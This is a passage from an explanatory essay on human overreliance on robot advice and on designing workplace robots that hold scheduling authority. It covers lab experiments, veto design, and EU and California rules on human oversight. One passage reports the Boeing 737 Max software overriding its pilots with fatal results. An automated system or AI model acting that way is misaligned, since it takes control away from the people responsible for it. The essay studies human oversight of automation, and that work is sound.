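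The robot disagreed with participants too often, but this was only a faint clue that it was wrong. A participant who is right 72% of the time and a good robot that is right 80% of the time would disagree in about 4 of 12 rounds if they made mistakes independently, compared with 6 for this robot.

People seem to have weighed their own uncertainty. Among those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed, initial confidence averaged 66, compared with 49 among those who changed it. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also followed it more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not only because they deferred to it as an authority.

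The robot's body made no detectable difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answer in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the machine that used text. Removing the robot's face and voice would therefore have prevented little of the overreliance in this task.

### Advice to hospital staff

People who know the job well may be better at rejecting bad advice. Gombolay and colleagues tested this in *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (2016), which they expanded into a journal paper in 2018. Nurses and doctors from a labour ward had to coordinate patient care while either a physical robot or a computer gave them a mix of good and deliberately poor recommendations.

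Staff accepted the good advice 90% of the time. They accepted bad advice and rejected good advice about as often with the robot as with the computer. When the quality of the advice changed partway through, staff with the robot adjusted better than those with the computer.

Because this study included both good and bad advice, it comes closer than most to measuring everything in the formula. It also gives a reason to doubt that a robot's body makes people gullible. But the staff made these kinds of decisions at work every day, so they could compare each recommendation with what they would have done themselves, while the people judging drone images had only a vague memory to go on. The difference in results may therefore have more to do with expertise and the chance to check the advice than with the robots.

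Even people who can check a robot's work may stop doing so. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) used videos to help participants imagine that they had gone on a long safari and left a robot at home to feed their cat. Each day they could go on an enjoyable excursion or make a dull trip to check on the cat. The robot worked nearly perfectly for three weeks, and participants checked less and less. In the fourth week it failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant had stopped checking.

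In the formula, the robot's reliability and the person's response to its errors are separate quantities. In this study, however, a good record made people less likely to catch a failure. That is partly sensible, since checking a reliable robot is usually a waste of time. But people learn only how reliable the robot has been, which may differ from how reliable it is today.

### Mistakes by a robot in charge

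A robot that gives orders can get people to act on its errors even when they have noticed them. In *What If It Is Wrong*, Karli, Cao and Huang (2023) had people follow two recipes on a pretend stove while a physical robot arm handed them the ingredients. Once in each recipe, the robot delivered the wrong ingredient, such as a mushroom instead of a sausage, and then replaced it with the right one. Participants could check the ingredients against the recipe on a screen.

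As a supervisor, the robot gave step-by-step instructions and decided when to hand over each item. As a subordinate, it said it was still learning and waited for the participant to ask for each item by name.

Participants cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor and in none of 35 with the subordinate. In four of the nine, they said they had not noticed the mistake. In the other five, they pointed it out aloud and used the ingredient anyway. One person asked "what if it is wrong", picked up the mushroom, checked the recipe and put the mushroom in the pot.

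Showing users more about what a robot has done would not have stopped those five people, because they didn't need better information. Karli and colleagues think that the wish to obey authority overrode their own judgement. But the cooking was not real and nobody was going to eat the food, so some may have followed the robot because they didn't care whether a mushroom went into the soup.

The two roles differed in more than authority. A person who has just asked the subordinate for a sausage has it in mind and will notice a mushroom, while a person waiting for the supervisor's next instruction has to compare it with the screen. This could explain why four people with the supervisor missed the error, but not why the other five went along with it. The subordinate had also called itself a learner, which warned people to expect mistakes.

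Karli and colleagues also excluded five people who had worked with the supervisor but did not rate it as having authority. If such people are less likely to obey, excluding them raised the rate. Even if none of the five had ever used a wrong ingredient, the rate would still have been 9 of 40 trials, well above zero.

The result resembles those of the obedience experiments, in which people argued with a robot and then did as it asked. It also suggests that people may do so when they know the robot has made a factual mistake and nobody is urging them on.

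### Promises and explanations

After a mistake, a robot can try to win back people's trust, which researchers call trust repair. In the second recipe, Karli and colleagues had the robot admit its error after three seconds. It then either promised to do better next time or explained that its vision system sometimes confused foods of the same colour.

Participants rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 100 after each recipe. After the first, in which the robot didn't mention its mistake, the supervisor scored 63 and the subordinate 58. This difference was not significant, so people did not judge the supervisor more harshly for its error. After the second, the scores were 73 and 62, a significant difference. Trust rose by about 9 points on average among people who heard the promise and by about 4 among those who heard the explanation. People also smiled or nodded more often at the promise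 (9 of 15 cases) than at the explanation (5 of 17).

However, everyone first did the recipe without an apology, so trust may have risen partly because people had got used to the robot. A third group, in which the robot stayed silent about its mistake both times, would have shown how much of the rise came from what it said. The comparison between the promise and the explanation doesn't have this problem, because both groups had the same amount of practice.

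The rise in trust may not have been a good thing. The robot made one mistake in each recipe, so it was no more reliable at the end than at the beginning. People could not tell from the promise when the robot would fail again, and the experiment ended before the robot could keep or break it. The explanation was more useful, because someone who knows that the robot confuses foods of the same colour can check only the green vegetables. In the formula, a promise may raise both $a$ and $b$, while a good explanation could lower $b$ alone. The study measured trust after the second recipe, but not whether people got better at catching errors.

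One participant said that a promise would work only the first few times. That seems likely, since people would have more reason to distrust the robot each time it promised to improve and didn't.

Admitting the mistake may have been more valuable than either follow-up. Eight of the nine cases in which people used a wrong ingredient came from the first recipe, when the robot said nothing. In the second recipe, the robot usually admitted its mistake while people were still wondering what to do, but by then they had also seen it get an ingredient wrong once. The robot could admit its mistakes within three seconds because it had been programmed to make them, whereas a robot that makes mistakes unintentionally would first have to detect them.

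None of the robots in these experiments could really argue. The drone adviser chose from prepared sentences, and the cooking robot had a script. A robot that speaks through a language model could answer someone who asks what happens if it is wrong. If its answer shows how it reached its conclusion, the person may find the error. But a fluent reason that has little to do with how the robot decided may make the error harder to find than no reason at all. An experiment could test this by giving the same robot, with the same errors, either a fixed script or free conversation, and counting how often people accept its right and wrong advice.

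### Do people in a laboratory feel safe?

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that participants assume no university would let them come to harm. Robinette and colleagues raised it about their own study. According to the Christian Science Monitor, they suggested that participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Georgia Tech, where they did the research, thanks its fire safety office for supporting the work, and a participant could well have assumed that someone responsible for safety was involved.

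If participants did reason like this, their behaviour was not a mistake. Following a strange robot through fake smoke or putting a mushroom in a pretend soup does them no harm, and it may be the quickest way to find out what the researchers want.

Salem and colleagues found direct evidence for the objection: some of their participants said they had complied because it was an experiment. The researchers had not asked about this, so the real number may be higher. Some people also saw the robot as an extension of whoever had programmed it, and a few mentioned Milgram. A reviewer of the study pointed out that trust requires people to see some risk or have something at stake.

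But whether people followed the robot depended on what it did, which we wouldn't expect if they were merely playing along. In the smoke-filled building, fewer people followed the robot once it made mistakes during the emergency. In the virtual evacuation, the share who followed ranged from 75% to almost none, depending on what they had seen, even though they were all sitting safely at a computer. When judging drone strikes, people were more reluctant to give up an answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies", which suggests that they took the imaginary deaths somewhat seriously.

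The objection also predicts that people should follow a faulty robot more readily the safer they feel. Toon reports something closer to the opposite. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, but people deferred more with smoke and an alarm. The comparison is loose because the simulated and physical studies differed in other ways. Wagner says that attempts to confirm the simulation results with physical experiments have had mixed success.

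So participants probably followed the robot more often because they felt safe, but that can't explain the differences between conditions. The finding that every participant followed the robot in the mock fire is therefore a poor guide to what people would do in a real one. Mistakes during the emergency mattered more than earlier ones, and that finding is more likely to hold in a real fire.

Real danger could make people rely on a robot too much or too little. Wagner notes that emergencies trigger fight-or-flight responses, which can impair judgement, and he says people in them are likely to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. That would increase overreliance. But many people assume a fire alarm is false. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot telling such people to leave would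 first have to overcome underreliance.

The little evidence from groups suggests the same. Wagner cites a 2015 test in which only about 12% of people followed a physical robot's guidance during a simulated evacuation. Far more people followed a robot in the smoke-filled building, where they faced it without a crowd. The lower figure may be more relevant because most buildings that need an evacuation robot contain crowds, but it comes from a single test of a different robot.

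Researchers can't settle the matter by putting participants in real danger. Salem and colleagues point out that an ethics board is unlikely to approve a truly risky experiment, and that people would probably still feel safe in one it had approved. If researchers fake the danger convincingly, participants might panic and hurt themselves, and Wagner warns that word of the deception spreads so fast on a campus that researchers have only a few days to finish. He proposes testing many variations in simulation or virtual reality first, then repeating the most promising ones in a few realistic experiments.

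Some evidence comes from everyday technology outside the laboratory, but it is poor. Salem and colleagues mention a claim from a tabloid newspaper that satellite navigation contributed to 300,000 car accidents in Britain. Even if the number were right, it would not show how many accidents the devices prevented, or how many of the drivers were following a wrong instruction rather than looking at the screen.

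The objection matters less for ordinary work than for fires. A worker who builds from a kit with a missing brick is also in no danger, and usually loses only a few minutes. She is in much the same position as the people in the pretend kitchen, except that she has to work with the same robot the next day and explain to a supervisor why the kit was wrong.

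## Designing a robot that holds authority

Workers need to know whether they may refuse a robot's schedule when they doubt it, and their employer has to decide this before the first shift. Three groups of researchers have given relevant advice, but parts of it contradict each other if taken literally.

### Three recommendations

Gombolay and colleagues advised in 2015 that robots should have as much autonomy as possible over a team's coordination, because people plan slowly and may not know how to make good use of a teammate with unusual abilities. A human who fetches parts will notice if one builder keeps her busy all day and can object, but a robot can't object unless it has some authority over its own time. The researchers also argued that giving workers more control over the robot isn't enough to make them more satisfied. Participants valued a robot co-leader less than a human one, and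 the researchers thought that giving the robot still more authority might narrow that gap.

Saunderson and Nejat recommended that robots meant to persuade people should act as peers, offer rewards and avoid being authoritative. University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* gives the example of a robot that asks somebody to take their medication. The person can refuse, and a commanding manner would give them a reason to refuse that is unrelated to the medicine. Saunderson doesn't rule out robots as leaders, but he told Popular Science that they would probably have to lead more as peers.

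*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) argues that automation must defer to people. Its reasoning is that people are responsible for what a system does even while the automation is in control, so they must be able to take full control of it. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Its software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. They argue that, besides an off switch, people need the time and spare attention to step in, and that the system should avoid unduly swaying their judgement.

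This advice is one of fourteen heuristics that Jalaeian and colleagues drew from 120 articles. They revised the heuristics after 21 practitioners gave feedback on whether designers could understand and apply them. Nobody has yet shown that teams work better with systems that follow the heuristics, and the researchers call for tests of this.

### Where the advice conflicts

Much of the disagreement arises because each group considered different decisions. Gombolay and colleagues looked at who does which job. Saunderson and Nejat studied whether a person would freely change her answer, and Jalaeian and colleagues address who prevails when a person and a machine disagree. A robot could politely allocate all sixteen jobs in the Lego workshop and still give way whenever somebody overruled it.

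Researchers still disagree about what should happen when nobody objects. Jalaeian and colleagues rank technology by how assertive it is, from doing nothing, through making recommendations, to interrupting people, blocking their work or taking over. They want designers to be conservative with assertiveness because a misleading interruption can do a lot of damage. Even a suggested schedule counts as moderately assertive, and a robot that assigns every job and starts the clock comes close to a takeover. Gombolay and colleagues recommended roughly that kind of robot in 2015, but a later experiment of theirs, in which people lost track of the team, led them to advise that people keep the main authority wherever they are likely to have to step in. This brings the two positions fairly close, and the choice depends on how often the robot will fail and how much harm a clumsy takeover would do.

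The advice to present robots as peers is harder to apply when a robot has real power. Suppose a company introduces a scheduling robot as "just there to help", but workers are not allowed to refuse its schedule. They may resist the robot less because of this label, but some will also treat the schedule as a suggestion and be disciplined for not following it. A friendly manner does no harm, but a robot with this much authority should not be given a title that presents it as a helper.

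### Which decisions the robot gets

Asking a person takes time, so it pays only if she is likely to decide better. Suppose the robot would make the right decision with probability $r$ and the person with probability $h$. A wrong decision costs $L$ minutes of work, and asking costs $c$ minutes. On average, the robot should ask if:

$$(h-r)\,L > c$$

If the person is right 90% of the time, the robot is right 80% of the time, and a mistake wastes 30 minutes, asking the person saves 3 minutes on average. That is more than the 2 minutes an interruption takes, so the robot should ask. If the robot is right 88% of the time, asking saves only 0.6 minutes, so the robot should decide alone.

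Under this rule, higher stakes make it more important that the better decision-maker decides, whether that is the person or the robot. If the robot is better, asking the person makes things worse. Some decisions should still go to people for reasons other than accuracy. For example, an employee facing dismissal can reasonably demand that a person take responsibility for the decision, however accurate the software's predictions are.

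In *Who Takes the Lead?* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether AI systems involve people when people are better placed to act. The experiment used software, not a robot. A language model and a human each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn, so the model either moved its own figure, asked the human to move and recommended a direction, or let the human move without a recommendation.

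The researchers varied the starting distances so that either one figure needed five moves and the other seven, or both needed five. The researchers also had each model solve 50 mazes alone to measure its ability. The last three columns show how often the model involved the human on the first turn.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equally close | Human closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
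| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models mostly involved the human when doing so helped. Command R, an older and weaker model, involved the human most often when the human had no advantage. Averaged over the three conditions, it involved the human on 42.5% of first turns, compared with about 28% for the others. A manager who judged the models by how often they consulted people would therefore rate the worst model as the most collaborative.

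No model let the human choose the direction unaided on the first turn. That was sensible in this maze, because the models had the whole map and the human saw only the area around their own figure. In a factory, the worker often knows things that the robot doesn't, and the same approach would waste that knowledge. The human also had no way to claim a turn, so the model had sole authority over who moved. These results are only a first indication, because the study covers four models and its four human players helped write the paper.

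The contrast between the Lego workshop and the factory study also suggests that the best division depends on the task.

### Telling people what the robot may decide

Experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that people accept a robot's power more readily when they know a good reason for it. An announcement of the robot's promotion should therefore include the reason. It should probably come from a manager, because people may wonder who agreed to the promotion if the robot announces it.

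It should also cover the limits. Mavridou and colleagues separate requirements about who controls what at a given moment from those that set the system's boundaries, such as a human's right to override it. Workers need to know both, for example that the robot is doing the allocation this morning and that it can never cancel a break.

The robot's goals can change too. A robot that plans for speed in the morning and for even workloads in the afternoon may look the same all day but give a worker quite different jobs. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a system always display its current mode, its goal in that mode, and what would make it switch. They also want people to be able to predict what the system will do next, because otherwise people can only react.

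None of the experiments described here compared teams that knew the limits of a robot's authority with teams that didn't. The experiments by Cao and colleagues come closest, but they varied the reasons for the robot's power rather than the limits on it, and their robot was mostly virtual.

### Using workers' preferences

In 2017, Gombolay and colleagues tested a physical robot and found that people liked it least when it asked for their preferences and then went against them. A robot should therefore ask for people's preferences only when it can act on them.

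A scheduler has to treat a wish differently from a limit. A worker who may not lift heavy parts sets a limit that no plan may break. If she merely prefers wiring to testing, the scheduler can weigh that against other goals, for example by choosing the plan with the lowest value of

$$T + \lambda D$$

where $T$ is the finishing time in minutes, $D$ is the number of jobs that go to somebody who dislikes them, and $\lambda$ is the number of minutes the company will give up to avoid one such job. Take a plan that finishes in 180 minutes with four disliked jobs, and another that takes 185 minutes with one. If $\lambda$ is 3, they score 192 and 188, so the robot chooses the slower plan. If $\lambda$ is 1, they score 184 and 186, and it chooses the faster one.

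The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how much the company cares about its workers' wishes, so no algorithm can work it out and somebody has to choose it. If nobody does, the programmer has in effect set it to zero. Workers could reasonably ask to see the value or to negotiate it.

Workers' preferences can also conflict. Gombolay and colleagues describe a planning tool called Mobi, which collects constraints from many people and guides those people when it can't satisfy every constraint. A scheduling robot could do the same. If two workers asked for the only wiring bench, it could show them the conflict instead of turning one of them down without explanation.

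### Reasons, confidence and mistakes

Jalaeian and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. A global explanation covers how the system works in general, including what data it uses and when it tends to fail. A local explanation covers why the system made a particular decision and how confident it is. They also suggest showing which information both the person and the machine have, which only one of them has, and which neither has. For a scheduling robot, that list may be the most useful part. If a worker can see that the robot has no information about the trainee who starts today, she knows what to check.

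A general warning seems to do little. The robot in the drone experiment had given one, and people still changed more than half of the answers it disagreed with. There was no group without the warning, so it may have helped somewhat. With a specific explanation like the cooking robot's, people at least know where to look, although that study did not test whether it helped them catch errors. Without an explanation, people may not see a robot's reasons at all, as happened with most people in the Tangram study.

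A robot's stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate. About nine in ten of the schedules it rates 90% likely to finish on time should do so. Even then, a robot can be very confident and wrong when something has changed that it can't detect, such as mud on a camera. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore want displays to help people notice when this happens without relying on the robot to report it. A schedule could list its main assumptions, such as that the one o'clock delivery has arrived. Anyone who sees that the loading bay is empty would then know the plan is wrong. None of the experiments described here varied how much confidence a physical robot displayed.

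The cooking experiment suggests that robots should admit mistakes promptly. They will miss many of their own mistakes, so people also need a quick way to report them, and each report should reach everyone following the same schedule.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

One compromise, suggested by some participants in the Lego workshop, is to let the robot assign the work and let people override it. This would seem to satisfy both Gombolay et al. and Jalaeian et al., but none of the experiments described here tested it for task allocation.

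At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in which teams sent robots through a mock disaster, most teams had a supervisor review and approve a few actions at each step, and went back to manual control when the autonomy failed. The supervisors were trained engineers watching one robot. Gombolay and colleagues cite other research in which people did worse, and felt much busier, once they had more than two robots to operate, so a shift lead with a veto over six robots may not have time to use it.

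To stop a bad schedule, a person has to look at it in time, see what is wrong, be willing to object, and get the robot to stop. If each of these steps succeeds 80% of the time, the veto stops only 41% of bad schedules.

The record of vetoes won't reveal this by itself. Suppose a fraction $e$ of schedules is faulty and people veto a fraction $d$ of the faulty ones, and none of the good ones. The chance of seeing no veto in $n$ schedules is:

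$$(1-ed)^n$$

After 1,000 schedules without a veto, $ed$ is probably below about 0.3%, because at that value the chance of such a run is only 5%. The robot could be excellent, producing about 3 faulty schedules in 1,000, with a team that would catch every one. Or the robot could be poor and the team could have largely stopped checking. If 100 of the 1,000 schedules were faulty and people had a 3% chance of catching each, they would veto about three on average, and could by luck veto none. A clean record therefore doesn't prove that a company's oversight is good, because either situation could produce it.

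A robot that schedules work could test whether people catch its errors by occasionally posting a schedule with a known mistake, such as two people assigned to a bench for one, and withdrawing it before anybody starts work. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons among the X-rays of real bags and recording how many the screeners catch. Workers would have to know about the practice in advance, or they would stop trusting the robot when they discovered the first planted error.

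People may also see a fault and let it pass, as five did in the pretend kitchen. An employer can make this more likely, for example by requiring workers to justify every veto in writing but never an approval. Workers who don't use their veto can end up worse off than if they had none, because after an accident the company can point out that they could have objected.

To take over the whole schedule, a worker needs the skill to plan it as well as a button. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people should be able to do the work without the automation if they have to. Skills fade without practice, so a company that relies on a worker as a backup should have her plan a shift regularly. This reduces efficiency somewhat but keeps her familiar with the jobs.

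### An assembly cell with three workers

Imagine that Ana, Ben and Carla build electrical control boxes. A robot brings them parts and schedules the work, and a shift lead looks after their cell and two others. The company could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | What the robot does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own route and deliveries | Decides | Anyone can stop it |
| Order and timing of jobs already allocated | Decides, then shows the change | Anyone can object |
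| Allocation for the next day | Posts a plan the afternoon before | The plan stands unless a worker objects |
| Moving somebody to a different job during the shift | Proposes | Each worker affected has to agree |
| Missed deadlines and clashing objections | Sets out the options | The shift lead decides |
| Breaks, overtime, injuries and discipline | Refers the question without a recommendation | The shift lead decides |

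The next day's plan takes effect if nobody objects, but a change during the shift needs explicit approval. A worker has time to read the plan the afternoon before, so her silence is some evidence that she accepts it. If she is in the middle of a wiring job, her silence may only mean that she hasn't noticed the proposed change.

The robot does all the ordinary sequencing, because it is quick at this and a mistake wastes only minutes. It makes no recommendation on discipline, because a recommendation would influence the shift lead before she had heard the worker's account.

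Now suppose Carla objects to wiring after lunch because her wrist hurts. The afternoon's plan gives Ana 170 minutes of work, Ben 175 and Carla 180. Carla's share includes wiring four boxes, at 15 minutes each. The cell should finish after 180 minutes, and a truck collects the boxes after 210 minutes.

1. The robot takes the wiring off Carla's list at once. It doesn't ask for a reason or make her wait for a decision.
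2. It looks for a new plan. Ana hasn't learned to wire. Ben can do it, but he needs 20 minutes per box. He can give Carla five tests, which take either of them 12 minutes each, and none of his other jobs.
3. It works out the effect. Ben gains 80 minutes of wiring and loses 60 minutes of tests, so he now has 195 minutes of work. Carla stays at 180.
4. It shows all three that they would finish 15 minutes later but still before the truck leaves, and asks Ben and Carla to agree to their new jobs.
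5. If they agree, the plan takes effect. If either refuses, the robot passes the question to the shift lead together with the figures.

Ben's agreement matters because Carla's objection has made his afternoon longer. In a team, deferring to one worker can mean imposing on another, so advice to defer to people works less well than it does with one person and one machine. A robot that gave in to whoever objected would also favor the people who complained loudest. If the truck left after 190 minutes, no plan would finish in time unless Carla did wiring. The shift lead, who unlike the robot can borrow somebody from another cell, would then have to choose between doing that and delivering late.

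Carla might also object every day because she finds wiring dull. The robot could publish how often each worker has done the wiring this month and let the team resolve the matter. It shouldn't try to judge whether her wrist really hurts. The company should keep the record of objections out of her performance review, or the others will learn not to object.

The arrangement loses some of the speed that Gombolay and colleagues found, since people now read plans and answer questions. The loss would depend mostly on how often plans change during a shift. In a cell where parts arrive late every hour, asking for agreement each time would frustrate the workers, who might well prefer to let the robot move them around within limits they had set beforehand.

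### Who answers for the robot's decisions

A robot can't be held accountable for a bad schedule, because it loses nothing by being wrong and can't compensate anybody. The company has to name an accountable person who has the power to change the robot's rules. Wikipedia's contributors could similarly appeal to a committee that instructed ClueBot's developers. Experiments have measured how responsible people feel alongside a robot and whom observers blame, but none of those described here tested whether naming an accountable person improves a team's decisions. The law has begun to require a similar arrangement, mainly for decisions that threaten a person's job.

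The main EU law here is the AI Act of 2024. Its human oversight rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the overseers must be able to override the system's decisions or stop it. As adopted, the Act counts AI as high-risk when employers use it to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. A robot that assigns wiring according to each worker's measured speed would probably count as high-risk.

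These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as employment, but in July the EU postponed them with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also amends the EU's regulation on machinery. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at 16 months for these uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. That moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI in employment, and warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause.

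The Act also requires providers to make overseers aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause this overreliance. A shift lead may know all about overreliance and still never use her veto, because she has three cells to run and ten seconds per schedule, and only her employer can give her more time.

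The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, is stricter but narrower. It covers people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, so a factory worker isn't covered just because a robot schedules her shifts. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

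California passed its own law on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employee must get a written notice that names a human to contact, and can request a description of the data about them that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of \$500. Once someone shows that an automated system was involved, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

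These safeguards don't extend to task allocation. An earlier bill would also have limited the use of AI in scheduling, but the governor vetoed it in 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026*. But the new law bars employers from using such systems to infer protected characteristics, which under California law include disabilities. This is another reason the robot in the assembly cell shouldn't speculate about Carla's wrist.

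The law might have changed little if it had applied to the San Francisco shop where the AI manager Luna recommended a dismissal. The employee was late so often that a reviewer could easily have corroborated the recommendation. If the lab relied primarily on Luna, it would have owed the employee a written notice. The lab might have denied relying primarily on Luna because its own staff had steered Luna towards the recommendation, but then it could hardly have kept describing the dismissal as the machine's decision.

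The rule on corroboration also has a weakness, because the reviewer may use the same data as the system. If a robot has logged Carla's wiring times wrongly, a manager who checks its verdict against the log will find that the two match. He would learn more by asking Carla. The law lists witness interviews among the evidence he may use but doesn't require them.
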